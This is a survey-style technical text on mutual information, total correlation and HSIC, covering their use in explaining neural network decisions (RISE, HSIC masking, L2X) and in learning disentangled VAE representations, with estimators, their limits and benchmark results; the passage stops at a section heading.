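# Information measures for explaining model decisions and learning disentangled representations

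## Dependence measures and the two tasks they are used for

Two quantities are statistically dependent when knowing the value of one changes what to expect of the other. A dependence measure is zero when the quantities are independent and higher the more strongly they depend on each other. The best known is mutual information, which comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. Total correlation extends mutual information from two variables to many. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) also measures dependence, but it does so by comparing how similar data points are, without estimating their probabilities.

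Neural network researchers use these measures for two tasks. In attribution, they score each part of an input by how much a trained model's decision depends on it. In disentanglement, they train a model on unlabelled data to summarise each input in a few numbers, called latent variables, each of which tracks a single property of the data, such as an object's size.

Disentanglement has roots in theories of perception. In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the senses recode incoming signals to remove redundancy, the part of a message that a receiver could predict from the rest. A code with no redundancy would consist of independent signals. In 1988 Ralph Linsker proposed information maximisation, or InfoMax, which treats a network as a communication channel that organises itself to pass on as much information about its input as it can. Researchers began using information theory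 to explain single decisions later. *Information-Theoretic Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a survey by Yu, Sanchez Giraldo and Principe, still listed explainable AI as a future topic. It suggested that information theory could help select the features that matter for a given example and generate representations that a person can interpret.

### Scoring the regions of an image

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examine a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, also detected a cow. They looked for the part of the picture responsible without needing access to the network's weights. They applied many random masks to the image, one at a time, each keeping some regions and darkening the others towards black, and recorded the probability that the classifier gave to "cow" each time. A pixel's score is the average cow probability over the masks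 that left the pixel visible. The highest scores fell on the one black sheep in the flock, and Petsiuk et al. suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) summarises such a record with a measure of dependence instead of an average. The method divides the image into patches and, in effect, keeps or blacks out each one independently with equal probability. Over many masks, it uses HSIC to measure how strongly the model's output depends on whether each patch was kept. The closer the two are to being independent, the less that patch matters to the decision.

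Such maps need their own test, and Petsiuk and colleagues propose two automatic scores. They object to comparing the maps with outlines that people have drawn around the objects, because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it, and a correct map that highlights the road would then score badly. For the deletion score, one removes pixels from the image, most important first, and measures the area under the curve of the model's probability for the class against the fraction of pixels removed. A low area is good, because removing the right pixels should make the probability fall early. For the insertion score, one starts from an image without the details and adds pixels in the same order, and a high area is good.

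Suppose an image has four equal regions and the class probability starts at 0.9. If deleting the regions in the order one map ranks them lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and then 0, the deletion score is about 0.23. If another map ranks the regions badly and the probability falls to 0.88, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0, the score is about 0.68.

Both scores depend on what replaces the missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may mistake an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas for a balloon. They therefore begin insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings, and blurring would then remove very little information.

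### Separating position, size and shape

The standard test case for disentanglement is a set of simple drawings. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) uses 737,280 synthetic images, one for each combination of 3 shapes (heart, oval and square), 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. These five properties are the factors of variation. The model receives the pixels but no labels. In a disentangled representation, one latent variable would track only horizontal position, another only size, and so on.

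The model in that work is a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It has two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over the latent variables z, usually a bell curve with its own mean and width for each variable. The decoder takes a random draw from that distribution and turns it back into a distribution over images, p(x|z). Training adjusts both networks to raise

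E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where the average E runs over draws of z from the encoder. The reconstruction term on the left is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence on the right is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and zero when they coincide. Here it penalises the encoder for straying from a fixed prior p(z), typically independent bell curves centred on zero. The difference between the two terms is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the model gives to the image, so raising it pushes the model towards a better account of the data.

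Neither term involves position or size, and a plain VAE often mixes them. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) demonstrates this on a small scale with images of a single blurred dot that vary only in the dot's horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread these two factors over four latent variables, while a β-VAE, which multiplies the divergence term by a constant β (here 150), used two. The drawings of hearts, ovals and squares, now known as dSprites, are harder to disentangle. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) shows a representative model whose latent variables captured size and the two positions but not rotation or shape. A supervised model shown for comparison captured only the same three factors.

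### From entropy to total correlation

The information measures all build on entropy, the uncertainty in a variable before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits, because its outcome is easier to guess. The joint entropy H(X,Y) applies the same formula to pairs of values, and the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty left in Y after observing X.

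Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Mutual information also equals the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(x,y) and the product p(x)p(y), which would be the joint distribution if X and Y were independent. It is therefore zero exactly when they are independent. It is also symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X.

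Conditional mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about Y from learning X when Z is already available:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, write the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) as I(X,Z;Y) − I(Z;Y), the information X and Z together provide about Y minus the information Z alone provides.

Total correlation, which Satosi Watanabe introduced in 1960, covers any number of variables:

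TC(X₁,…,Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁,…,Xₙ).

For two variables, total correlation reduces to mutual information. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, also found it called multi-information and integration. In dSprites, the factors have entropies of 5 bits for each of the two positions, 2.58 for size, 5.32 for rotation and 1.58 for shape, which add up to 19.49 bits. Their joint entropy is log₂ 737,280, also 19.49 bits, so their total correlation is zero. This is a reason to train latent variables towards low total correlation, since a set that matched the true factors one for one would have none.

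Correlation is simpler to compute than mutual information, but it measures only linear relations. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², then X determines Y completely, but their correlation is zero because the rising half of the curve cancels the falling half. Their mutual information is 0.918 bits, the full entropy of Y. A neural network's output is rarely a linear function of its input, so an attribution method based on correlation could miss important regions of the input.

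HSIC also detects curved relations, but it does so with kernels. A kernel is a function that returns a large value for two similar data points and a small one for two dissimilar points. HSIC takes one kernel for X and one for Y, and in effect checks whether samples that are alike in X also tend to be alike in Y. Novello and colleagues explain that HSIC is a squared distance between the joint distribution and the product of the separate distributions, which are the same two objects that mutual information compares. With a rich enough kernel, it is zero only when X and Y are independent. Its value is not in bits and changes with the kernel, so HSIC is better suited to ranking the patches of one image than to comparing values across studies.

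### Three examples with two bits

Small logic circuits show how these quantities behave when several inputs act together. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Y = X₁ AND X₂. Y is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which has probability 1/4, so H(Y) = 0.811 bits. If X₁ is 0, Y must be 0. If X₁ is 1, Y equals X₂ and has 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left after observing X₁ is therefore 0.5 bits, and I(X₁;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Observing X₂ as well removes the rest, so I(X₂;Y|X₁) = 0.5 bits. The two contributions add up to 0.811 bits, the entropy of Y.

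Next let Y = X₁ XOR X₂, which is 1 when the inputs differ. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of X₁, so X₁ alone gives 0 bits about Y, and by symmetry so does X₂. Together they determine Y and give 1 bit. Every pair of the three variables is independent, so only a measure computed on all three together can detect the dependence.

In the copy case, the inputs are no longer independent, because X₁ and X₂ are both identical to Y, a single fair coin flip. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) uses this as its basic example of redundancy. Each input alone gives 1 bit about Y, but X₂ adds 0 bits once X₁ is known.

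| Rule for Y | X₁ alone | X₂, given X₁ | Both inputs | Total correlation of X₁, X₂ and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers show a problem with any attribution method that scores features one at a time. A method that measures what each feature reveals alone gives both XOR inputs a score of zero, although together they determine the output. A method that measures what is lost when one feature is removed gives zero to both copies. Facial features in photographs can be redundant in a similar way. Novello and colleagues note that hiding one eye or the mouth may barely lower a classifier's output, while hiding both the eye and the mouth may lower it sharply, which is one reason to mask several regions at once.

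The two inputs to AND play identical roles, yet whichever is considered first is credited with 0.311 bits and the other with 0.5. Shapley values, from game theory, remove this asymmetry by averaging each input's credit over the possible orders, which gives each input about 0.406 bits.

The difference I(X₁;Y) − I(X₁;Y|X₂) does not separate overlap between inputs from joint action, because overlap raises it and joint action lowers it. It is +1 for the copies, −1 for XOR and −0.189 for AND. Harder and colleagues reject it as a measure of overlap for this reason, and Griffith and Koch construct a case with one bit of each, where the difference is zero. There is no agreed way to divide the information between overlap and joint action, even for AND. Timme and colleagues apply a decomposition by Paul Williams and Randall Beer that assigns 0.311 bits to overlap and 0.5 to joint action, whereas Griffith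 and Koch conclude from the earlier measures only that the joint part is above 0.189 bits and no greater than 0.5.

### Dependence in the data, in the model and in the world

Mutual information between a feature and a model's output can be positive even when the model never uses the feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with American health survey records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index (BMI). Changing a person's BMI in the records therefore cannot change the model's output. But BMI is correlated with features the model uses, so knowing only a person's BMI still gives some information about the prediction.

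Whether BMI receives credit depends on how the method treats the features it leaves out. Conditioning fills them in with values that tend to occur alongside the known features, while intervention fixes the known features and draws the rest independently of them. When Chen and colleagues computed Shapley values both ways, BMI received credit under conditioning and none under intervention.

They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they tested both methods on two problems. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features and reset the top ones to their average values one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which suits an applicant who wants to know what would change this particular model's prediction. For a biological question, they took real gene-expression data, simulated a drug response from 40 of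 1,000 genes, and fitted a sparse model. Here conditioning recovered more of the 40, because a sparse model may keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the one that drives the response. Intervention also has a known drawback, since it can evaluate the model on combinations of features that never occur together. The choice is still unsettled in applied work, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) audited predictions from US census data with both methods.

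Neither version establishes causes in the world. In the mortality model, higher systolic blood pressure lowered the predicted risk, but this describes the fitted coefficients and does not show that raising a patient's blood pressure would prolong life. The gene rankings do not prove causation either, because conditioning spreads credit over correlated genes, including some with no effect. This is acceptable for a shortlist of genes to test in the laboratory.

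Random masking is an intervention. The experimenter tosses an independent coin for each patch, so a dependence between one coin and the output can only come about through the model. A high score is therefore good evidence that showing or hiding the patch changes the output, at least on partly blacked-out versions of that one image. The total correlation of latent variables, however, depends on both the model and the dataset, so it can reflect dependence already in the data. If every large shape in dSprites were a heart and every small one a square, size and shape would be dependent in the data, and an encoder that recovered both correctly would have dependent latent variables too.

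## Estimating dependence from samples

In the coin and logic gate examples, we knew the probabilities, so we could calculate the entropies directly. For a real model, we have only samples, such as a few thousand masked images and the model's output for each, and we have to estimate the mutual information from those.

The obvious method is to sort each variable into bins, count the samples in each combination of bins, and put the frequencies into the formula. This works for two variables with few values and plenty of samples, though it tends to overstate the dependence. If X and Y are independent and each has 10 equally likely bins, 1,000 samples will spread a little unevenly over the 100 combinations by chance, and the estimate will average about 0.04 nats instead of zero. The method fails with more variables. Ten pixels with 10 bins each have 10 billion combinations, so almost every sample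 would be alone in its combination. Replacing the bins with a smooth density estimate does not help much. Yu and colleagues describe density estimation as notoriously hard in high dimensions, and most estimators in use therefore avoid it.

### Nearest neighbours

The best-known alternative dates from 2004, when Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger proposed what is now called the KSG estimator in *Estimating Mutual Information*. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) sets out its steps. For each sample (x, y), one finds the distance to its kth nearest neighbour, taking the larger of the gap in x and the gap in y as the distance. One then counts the samples that lie within that distance in x alone, n_x, and in y alone, n_y. The estimate in nats is

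I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩,

where N is the number of samples, the angle brackets are an average over them, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

Suppose there are 1,000 samples and k is 3. If 50 samples typically lie within the third-neighbour distance in x alone, and 50 in y alone, the formula gives −0.01 nats, which is practically zero. Samples that are close in x are then no more likely than others to be close in y. If only 10 samples lie within that distance in each variable, most samples that are close in x are also fairly close in y, and the formula gives 3.13 nats.

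KSG uses the same neighbour distance in the x, y and joint spaces to help the errors in H(X), H(Y) and H(X,Y) cancel when the three are combined. If each entropy were estimated separately, the distance to the kth neighbour would be much larger in the joint space than in x or y alone, and *MIC* (2008) explains that the errors would then probably not cancel. Kraskov and colleagues found numerically that the KSG estimate is zero for independent variables, apart from random fluctuation, in every case they tried. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016) later proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of samples grows.

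KSG needs only the samples and a choice of k, but it has two drawbacks here. The first is that repeated values make some neighbour distances zero, which can bias the result badly, according to *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a study of interstellar gas clouds. An on-or-off mask consists almost entirely of repeated values. The second is that the counts n_x and n_y change in jumps as the points move, so no gradient passes through them. KSG can still measure the dependence between a network's latent variables, but it cannot serve as a training objective for gradient descent.

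### Bounds with a learned distribution

A variational bound gets round the unknown distribution by putting a learned one in its place. David Barber and Felix Agakov published a simple lower bound of this kind in 2003. Let q(y|x) be any model that predicts Y from X, such as a neural network. Then

I(X;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|x)]

= H(Y) + E[log q(y|x)] + E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x))]

≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|x)].

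The last step drops a KL divergence, which is never negative. The better q predicts, the smaller this term is, and a perfect q gives the mutual information exactly.

For example, let X be a fair coin flip and let Y match X with probability 0.9. The mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A model that gives a match a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9 yields a lower bound of 0.478 bits, and one that always gives both outcomes a probability of 0.5 yields a bound of zero.

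Computing the bound requires sample pairs, the model q and the entropy H(Y). H(Y) is often unknown but fixed. If Y is the output of a model being explained, H(Y) does not change with the features shown, so one can maximise the bound without knowing H(Y). Gradients pass through q into whatever network produces x. L2X, which trains a selector to choose features, uses the bound in this way.

When H(Y) is neither known nor fixed, a different construction helps. It is easy to sample from both of the distributions that mutual information compares: real pairs come from the joint distribution, and shuffling the y values among the pairs gives samples from the product of the separate ones. MINE, or Mutual Information Neural Estimation, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network T(x, y), called a critic, to score real pairs above shuffled ones. It maximises

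E_real[T(x,y)] − ln E_shuffled[exp T(x,y)],

which is a lower bound on the mutual information for any T. The best critic is the logarithm of p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), up to a constant.

InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced the same year, uses the critic to pick out the true partner of x₁ from a batch of N pairs. The critic scores x₁ against every y in the batch, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The bound is ln N plus the average log-probability that the softmax gives to the true partner. If the critic gives every candidate the same score, each has probability 1/N and the bound is zero.

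Both bounds are differentiable and both are lower bounds, so they suit training that should increase mutual information. To reduce it, one needs an upper bound. CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound of Cheng and colleagues (2020), is

I(X;Y) ≤ E_real[log p(y|x)] − E_shuffled[log p(y|x)].

The upper bound holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log p(y) is at least the average of log p(y|x) over independent draws of x. The bound can be loose. For the noisy copy, it gives 1.268 bits, which is more than the entropy of Y. When p(y|x) is unknown, a learned q(y|x) replaces it, and whether the formula still gives an upper bound depends on how closely q matches p. If q gives the correct copy a probability of only 0.6, the formula returns 0.234 bits, which is less than half the true value.

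### Kernel matrices

To define HSIC exactly, take three independent pairs (x,y), (x′,y′) and (x″,y″), a kernel k for X and a kernel l for Y. Then

HSIC(X,Y) = E[k(x,x′) l(y,y′)] + E[k(x,x′)] E[l(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,x′) l(y,y″)].

If X and Y are independent, each expectation splits into the same product and the terms cancel. To estimate HSIC from p samples, one computes

tr(KHLH)/(p − 1)².

K is the p × p matrix of similarities between the x values, with entries K_ij = k(x_i, x_j), and L is the corresponding matrix for the y values. H is the centring matrix, with 1 − 1/p on the diagonal and −1/p elsewhere. Multiplying a matrix by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries.

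For example, suppose four samples have x values 0, 0, 1, 1, and both kernels equal 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise. If the y values are also 0, 0, 1, 1, the estimate is 4/9, or about 0.444. If the y values are 0, 1, 0, 1, each combination of x and y occurs once, and the estimate is zero.

The estimator requires no training or density estimation, and it is differentiable whenever the kernels are. On finite samples it is slightly too high on average, so independent data usually give a small positive value. To judge whether a value is larger than expected by chance, one can shuffle the y values many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high.

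The usual kernel for continuous data is the Gaussian, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how close two points must be to count as similar. If σ is far too small, each sample resembles only itself, K and L become identity matrices, and the estimate is 1/(p − 1) whatever the data. If σ is far too large, all samples look alike and the estimate goes to zero. As σ grows toward that limit, HSIC behaves like a squared covariance and would miss the dependence between X and X² in the earlier example. A common default is to set σ to the median distance between samples, which avoids both extremes, but this is a rule of thumb and can miss a relation that shows up only at a much finer scale.

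A kernel matrix can also yield an entropy. Yu, Alesiani and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional*, divide each entry K_ij by N√(K_ii K_jj), where N is again the number of samples. The eigenvalues λ_i of the resulting matrix A are non-negative and add up to 1, as probabilities do, and the matrix-based Rényi entropy of order α is

S_α(A) = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ λ_i^α.

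As α approaches 1, S_α(A) becomes −Σ λ_i log₂ λ_i, the ordinary entropy formula applied to the eigenvalues of A. For the joint entropy of two variables, one multiplies their matrices entry by entry and rescales the product to have trace 1. The mutual information is then S_α(A) + S_α(B) − S_α(A,B), and the total correlation of several variables is likewise the sum of their individual entropies minus their joint entropy.

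In the example with four samples, the eigenvalues for x are ½, ½, 0 and 0, which gives an entropy of 1 bit for any α. If y equals x, the joint entropy and the mutual information are also 1 bit. If y is 0, 1, 0, 1, the product matrix has four eigenvalues of ¼, so the joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is zero. These values agree with the ordinary entropies because the kernel only distinguishes equal samples from unequal ones. With a Gaussian kernel, the values depend on the bandwidth σ, as they do for HSIC. If σ is far too small, every variable has entropy log₂ N and any two variables appear to share log₂ N bits.

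The measure is differentiable and, unlike HSIC in its standard form, can handle more than two variables. It is also slower to compute, because finding the eigenvalues takes time proportional to N³. Yu, Alesiani and colleagues compared the two measures on synthetic data over 500 trials and found that theirs detected dependence more often over a wide range of α. They chose the tests themselves, although both datasets came from earlier work.

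### The cost of a guaranteed lower bound

The shuffled term in MINE uses an average of exponentials, which rare events can dominate. Suppose a critic gives a score of 20 to one shuffled pair in a million and 0 to the rest. The average of exp T is then about 486, and its logarithm is 6.2. But a sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs will almost certainly contain none of the rare pairs. Its average will then be 1, with a logarithm of 0, and the estimate will be 6.2 nats too high.

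In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove a limit on any method, however well designed, that uses N samples to compute a lower bound on mutual information that holds with probability at least 0.99 for every distribution. If N is at least 50, the computed bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 with probability at least 0.96, however large the true mutual information is. With 100,000 samples, this limit is 28 nats. Certifying 100 nats would require about 4 × 10²⁰ samples.

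The idea is easiest to follow in their related theorem about the KL divergence, where the upper limit is ln N. Suppose two distributions p and q are far apart, and a mixture draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of the probability that p gives it, so the divergence from p to the mixture is at most ln N. But with probability at least 1/4, N draws from the mixture include none from p and look exactly like draws from q. A method that is reliable for the mixture must therefore return at most ln N on such samples, and it must return the same value when the samples did come from q.

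InfoNCE has a ceiling of this kind. The bound is ln N, where N is the batch size, plus the average log-probability of the true partner. That log-probability cannot exceed zero, so the bound cannot exceed ln N, which is about 5.5 nats (8 bits) for a batch of 256. Averaging over more batches does not raise the ceiling, even if the dataset has millions of examples.

The theorem applies only to guaranteed lower bounds that assume nothing about the distribution. If the data are known to be Gaussian, the mutual information can be computed from their correlations, and estimating those does not take exponentially many samples. McAllester and Stratos suggest training two predictive models, using their cross-entropies as estimates of H(X) and H(X|Y), and subtracting the second from the first. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but the theorem does not limit how large it can be. They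 also found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a polynomial number of samples.

Very high mutual information is hard to measure even for Gaussian data. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, point out that two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have a mutual information of 6.56 nats. Lowering the correlation by one millionth, roughly the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, reduces this to 6.21 nats.

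### Benchmarks

Testing an estimator requires data whose mutual information is known, and for a long time this mostly meant normally distributed data. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) argue that such tests are too easy. They built 40 tasks with up to 25 dimensions per variable and up to 2 nats of mutual information, many by bending or stretching the variables in ways that leave the true value unchanged. With 10,000 samples, most estimators did well on one-dimensional and normal data. When only two pairs of dimensions were related and the others were noise, KSG recovered about 70% of the true value with 5 dimensions per variable and 10% with 25, while the neural estimators stayed stable.

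Foresti and colleagues used much higher values. In one test, they gave each estimator 100,000 samples from correlated normal variables with 2 nats of mutual information per dimension. They tested MINDE alongside KSG, MINE and InfoNCE. MINDE uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data, and measures how much its denoising of x changes when the model also receives y. The table gives average estimates over ten runs, in nats, for the version called MINDE-C.

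| Dimensions | True value | KSG | InfoNCE | MINE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.38 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 7.81 |
| 8 | 16 | 8.93 | 6.24 | 9.74 | 15.66 |
| 64 | 128 | 4.95 | 6.24 | 9.51 | 99.58 |

With a batch of 512, InfoNCE stops at its ceiling of ln 512, or 6.24 nats, and MINE levels off below 10. *InfoBridge* (2025) reports that both also fall short on data with 20 to 160 dimensions and true values of 10 to 80 nats, where its own diffusion-like method came closest. MINDE-C does far better at 64 dimensions, but its lead depends on the data. When Foresti and colleagues transformed the normal variables into uniform ones, which leaves the true value at 128, its estimate dropped to about 50. MINDE-C also needs many samples. With 100 samples of four-dimensional normal data and a true value of 8 nats, it returned 360, while KSG returned 3.35.

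Results are less consistent for heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are common. Czyż and colleagues found that Student distributions, the standard example, were hard for every estimator, and that shortening the tails beforehand removed only part of the error. *MINDE* (2023), which introduced the diffusion estimator, also found MINE limited on them. In the tests by Foresti and colleagues, with one to three dimensions, 10,000 samples and a true value of 5 nats, heavy tails raised MINE's error from 0.30 to 0.60 nats and InfoNCE's from 0.30 to 0.42, while KSG's hardly changed, from 0.83 to 0.78. Czyż and Foresti's groups may have reached different results because they built their data differently. In the Student tasks of Czyż and colleagues, the variables are uncorrelated and share information only through their extremes, which appear in few samples.

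More data does not always make estimates of mutual information accurate. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) tested estimators with an unlimited supply of fresh samples. Neural estimators recovered the true value for ten-dimensional Gaussian data after enough training, but every estimator underestimated it on another dataset of the same dimension.

For images, compression seems to matter more than the choice of estimator. Foresti and colleagues paired images of the same class, so the true mutual information is the entropy of the class label, which is at most 2.3 nats for ten classes. On raw images of handwritten digits, MINE was off by 0.40 nats at that maximum, and KSG and InfoNCE did not finish in the time allowed. On small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the neural estimators failed on raw pixels. After a trained network reduced each photograph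 to 16 numbers, KSG, MINE and InfoNCE all came within 0.03 nats of the true value. This case was favourable because the paired images shared only their class. Compression that discards information two variables share would lower the estimate.

### How estimation errors affect attribution and training

In attribution, the order of the scores usually matters most. An estimator that halves every score, or adds the same amount to each, leaves the map of important regions unchanged. The ceilings on the estimates also matter little when the features are patches that a mask keeps or removes with equal probability, as in the HSIC method of Novello and colleagues. Each patch has an entropy of 1 bit (0.69 nats), so it cannot share more information than that with the output. Random error is the greater risk there, because two patches of similar importance can swap ranks when there are too few masks.

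An error that varies from feature to feature can change how the features rank. In the table, as the number of dimensions increases from 8 to 64, the true value rises from 16 to 128 nats, but KSG's estimate falls from 8.93 to 4.95. Someone using KSG to compare a small group of features with a large one could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

An estimate that ranks codes correctly by their dependence can still change the result of training, because the objective combines it with other terms. Suppose a VAE can settle on one of two codes, and the objective adds the reconstruction error to the total correlation of the latent variables. Code A has an error of 10 and a total correlation of 2, and code B has 11 and 0.5. The true totals are 12 and 11.5, so minimising the objective should select B. If the estimator returns half of each total correlation, the totals become 11 and 11.25, and minimising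 the objective selects A. A larger weight on the penalty would correct a uniform underestimate like this one, but not an error that changes as the network learns. VAEs that penalise total correlation have this problem at every training step, because they must estimate it from batches of data throughout training.

Raising a lower bound on mutual information guarantees a minimum amount of it, but lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that mutual information falls, because the network can reduce the critic's score by encoding the dependence in a form that the critic doesn't detect. The bound can also saturate, as MINE does when it gives almost the same value for 16 nats as for 128. If MINE were used as a penalty, removing the first hundred nats of dependence would barely reduce the penalty.

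## Explaining a decision by learning which features to keep

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses Barber and Agakov's variational lower bound for attribution. Its method, L2X, trains a network called a selector to pick the k features of an input that carry the most information about another model's output. L2X treats that model as a black box. It needs the model's output probabilities for a set of inputs, but not labels or access to the model's weights.

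### How L2X works

Let X be an input with d features, and let Y be a class that occurs with the probability P(y|x) that the model gives it. For each input, the selector chooses a set S of k features, and X_S stands for their values. L2X seeks the selector that solves

max I(X_S;Y), with k features in S.

The set can differ from one input to the next. In one film review it might consist of "boring" and "unrealistic", and in another of "captivating" and "wonderful". The user chooses k.

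Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector keeps, for each input, the features x_S with the lowest expected value of log 1/P(Y|x_S), with Y drawn from the model's predictions for the whole input. Suppose the model gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive. If the word "captivating" alone implies a probability of 0.8, the expected value for that word is −0.9 log₂ 0.8 − 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.52 bits. For the word "film", which implies 0.5, it is 1 bit, so the selector should keep "captivating".

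Computing these values directly is impractical because the model accepts only complete inputs, which leaves P(y|x_S) unknown, and because there are too many sets to try. A 400-word review contains about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ sets of ten words.

L2X replaces P(y|x_S) with a learned q(y|x_S), as the variational bound allows. Strictly, every set of features needs its own q, but L2X trains a single network, the predictor, for all of them. The predictor's input has zeros in place of the features that the selector dropped. For text, L2X sets each dropped word's vector to zero.

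To avoid trying every set, L2X samples sets at random and improves the sampling by gradient descent. A choice between features is a jump, though, and no gradient passes through it. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the jump with a smooth approximation. The selector gives each feature i a probability p_i. One way to draw a feature with these probabilities is to add a random number G_i = −ln(−ln u_i) to each ln p_i, with u_i uniform between 0 and 1, and take the feature with the largest sum. The relaxation computes a softmax of the sums instead:

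C_i = exp((ln p_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((ln p_j + G_j)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close the weights come to selecting a single feature. For example, let three features have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let the uniform draws be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The sums are −0.14, 0.30 and −2.49, so this draw selects the second feature. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.38, 0.59 and 0.04. With τ = 0.1, the value that L2X uses, they are 0.01, 0.99 and 0.00.

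L2X makes k draws of this kind and gives each feature the largest weight it received in any of them. Two draws can land on the same feature, so a training step may keep fewer than k. The resulting mask V multiplies the input, and training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to raise

E[Σ_y P(y|X) log g(y|V⊙X)],

where g is the predictor's output and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is the variational bound without the constant H(Y).

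Once training ends, L2X no longer needs the predictor or the random numbers. One forward pass through the selector gives a weight for every feature of a new input, and the k features with the largest weights are the explanation. LIME and Kernel SHAP, two widely used methods that fit a simple additive model around each input, must evaluate the original model thousands of times per input. When Chen and colleagues timed the methods on 10,000 inputs, L2X was much faster than both, even with its training time included.

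### Tests of L2X

Chen and colleagues first used synthetic data, where they knew which features determined the label. They trained a neural network on each dataset, explained its outputs with six methods, and checked how highly each method ranked the true features. In the first three datasets, the inputs were ten independent normal variables:

- In a continuous version of XOR, the label depends on the product of two features, and neither is informative alone. L2X, SHAP and DeepLIFT, which passes differences in output back through the network, did best.
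- In "orange skin", the label depends on the sum of four squared features. All methods were close to perfect, and L2X and LIME varied least between inputs.
- In a nonlinear additive model, the label depends on four features through a sine, an absolute value, a linear term and an exponential. L2X did best.
- In the switch dataset, one feature determines which of two groups of four features sets the label. L2X did best here too.

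The other tests used real data, where nobody knows the true features. For these, Chen and colleagues introduced post-hoc accuracy, which measures how often the original model gives the same label to the full input and to a copy with the unselected features set to zero. The first model was a convolutional network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words, and the ten words L2X selected from each were enough to reproduce the network's label for over 90% of them.

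Chen and colleagues also showed the ten words to people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked whether the review was positive. Across 500 reviews, their answers matched the network's label 84.4% of the time. People who had read whole reviews in an earlier study scored 83.3%, so readers did about as well with the ten words as with the full text. For a second network, L2X chose one sentence per review. That sentence reproduced the network's label in 84% to 85% of cases, and human readers' answers matched the label in 77.4%.

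The image test used handwritten 3s and 8s from the MNIST collection and a network with 99.7% accuracy. L2X divided each image into 49 patches and kept four. The network gave those four patches the same label as the full image in 95.8% of cases.

These results are for L2X alone, so they do not show how much better it is than a simpler method on the same reviews or digits. Guessing would already match about half the labels. A long review also contains many words that convey its sentiment, so ten words that reproduce the label may not be the ones the network relied on.

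### What VIBI, INVASE and AIM change

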